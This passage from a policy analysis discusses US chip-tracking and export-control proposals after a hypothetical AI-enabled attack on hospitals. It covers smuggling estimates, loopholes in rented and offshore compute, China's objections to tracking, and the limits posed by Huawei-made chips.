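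After an attack, the same move would be easier still, because the United States already has export controls aimed at an adversary, and foreign chip buyers do not vote in American elections. Tang and Tran's specialists thought it "quite doable" to require screened users and approved locations for chips in foreign data centres, because the government can make these conditions of export. They thought a similar rule for data centres in the United States would raise harder legal questions.

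A rule for domestic chips would also look irrelevant after an attack by a foreign model. If a Chinese model had attacked American hospitals, a senator who wanted to track Microsoft's chips in Virginia would have to explain what Microsoft had done wrong. The rule would look more relevant if the attack had used a Chinese open-weight model on rented American servers, but even then the obvious remedy would be to make cloud companies check their customers.

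Smuggling is a substantial reason to track chip exports. Independent analysts cited in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Tracking could make future smuggling much riskier, though most of the chips already in China would never report to an American server.

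Tracking would do less about the chips in Thailand, which would pass a location check if Moonshot used them over the internet. Chinese companies also seem to have bought restricted chips for months through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, because of a gap in American rules that officials addressed only in May 2026. Those chips would also have passed a location check. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would cover rented chips by extending export controls to cloud services. It fits the Thai case better than any of the three grades of chip mandate.

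### China's reaction to tracking

China objected to tracking features before any law required them. In July 2025, eleven weeks after the Chip Security Act was introduced in the House, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for Chinese customers. The regulator cited American legislators' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia said its chips had no back doors or kill switches. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work.

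Beijing had other motives, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Tang and Tran describe reports that it approved some imports only if the buyer also bought domestic chips. Feith notes that China had received none of the more powerful H200s by April 2026, months after the United States agreed to sell them, and suggests that some officials in Beijing may want to force Chinese developers to rely on Huawei. Suspicion of tracking helps justify that policy, but it may still be sincere. An American government would probably react the same way if China offered to sell it chips that reported their location to Beijing.

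Tang and Tran warn that each extra layer of monitoring gives a country another reason to build its own computing industry, which shortens the time American companies have any influence there. This is a serious drawback for chips that Washington is willing to let China buy. It matters much less for the Chip Security Act's main target, the chips that China is not supposed to have, since smugglers will still want Blackwells even if the Chinese government disapproves of tracking.

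Buyers in friendly countries might tolerate a location check but hesitate to run their hospitals and banks on chips that a future American president could turn off. Nvidia seems aware of the danger and stresses that its location software cannot disable a chip. If Congress imposed this kind of use control on exports after an attack, it could push customers outside China towards Chinese suppliers as well.

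### Chips made in China

An American mandate cannot add features to chips that Chinese companies design and make in China, though there are not many of these for now. Feith cites estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce chips with the computing capacity of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, about 1–2% of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States. Huawei's newest chip still lags behind the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

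That severely limits training but not attacks. A B300 is much more powerful than an H100, so even Huawei's low figure is enough for more than 2,500 installations that could each run K3. According to 张, Huawei announced support for K3 on the day Moonshot released the parameters. 吕 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* that Moonshot's tests of the model included non-Nvidia processors. If the hospital attackers worked from a data centre full of Huawei chips, American tracking, workload reporting and use control would be useless.

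Congress could still try to keep the number of such chips low. The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make them, many of which come from Japan and the Netherlands. Feith thinks these controls may matter more than those on finished chips, but they depend on allies and would take years to have an effect after an attack. Chinese chips would have a tracking or shutdown feature only if the Chinese government agreed to it, as it does in *Plan A*. An attack that Americans blamed on China would make it easier to pass a tracking law for exports but much harder to reach that agreement.
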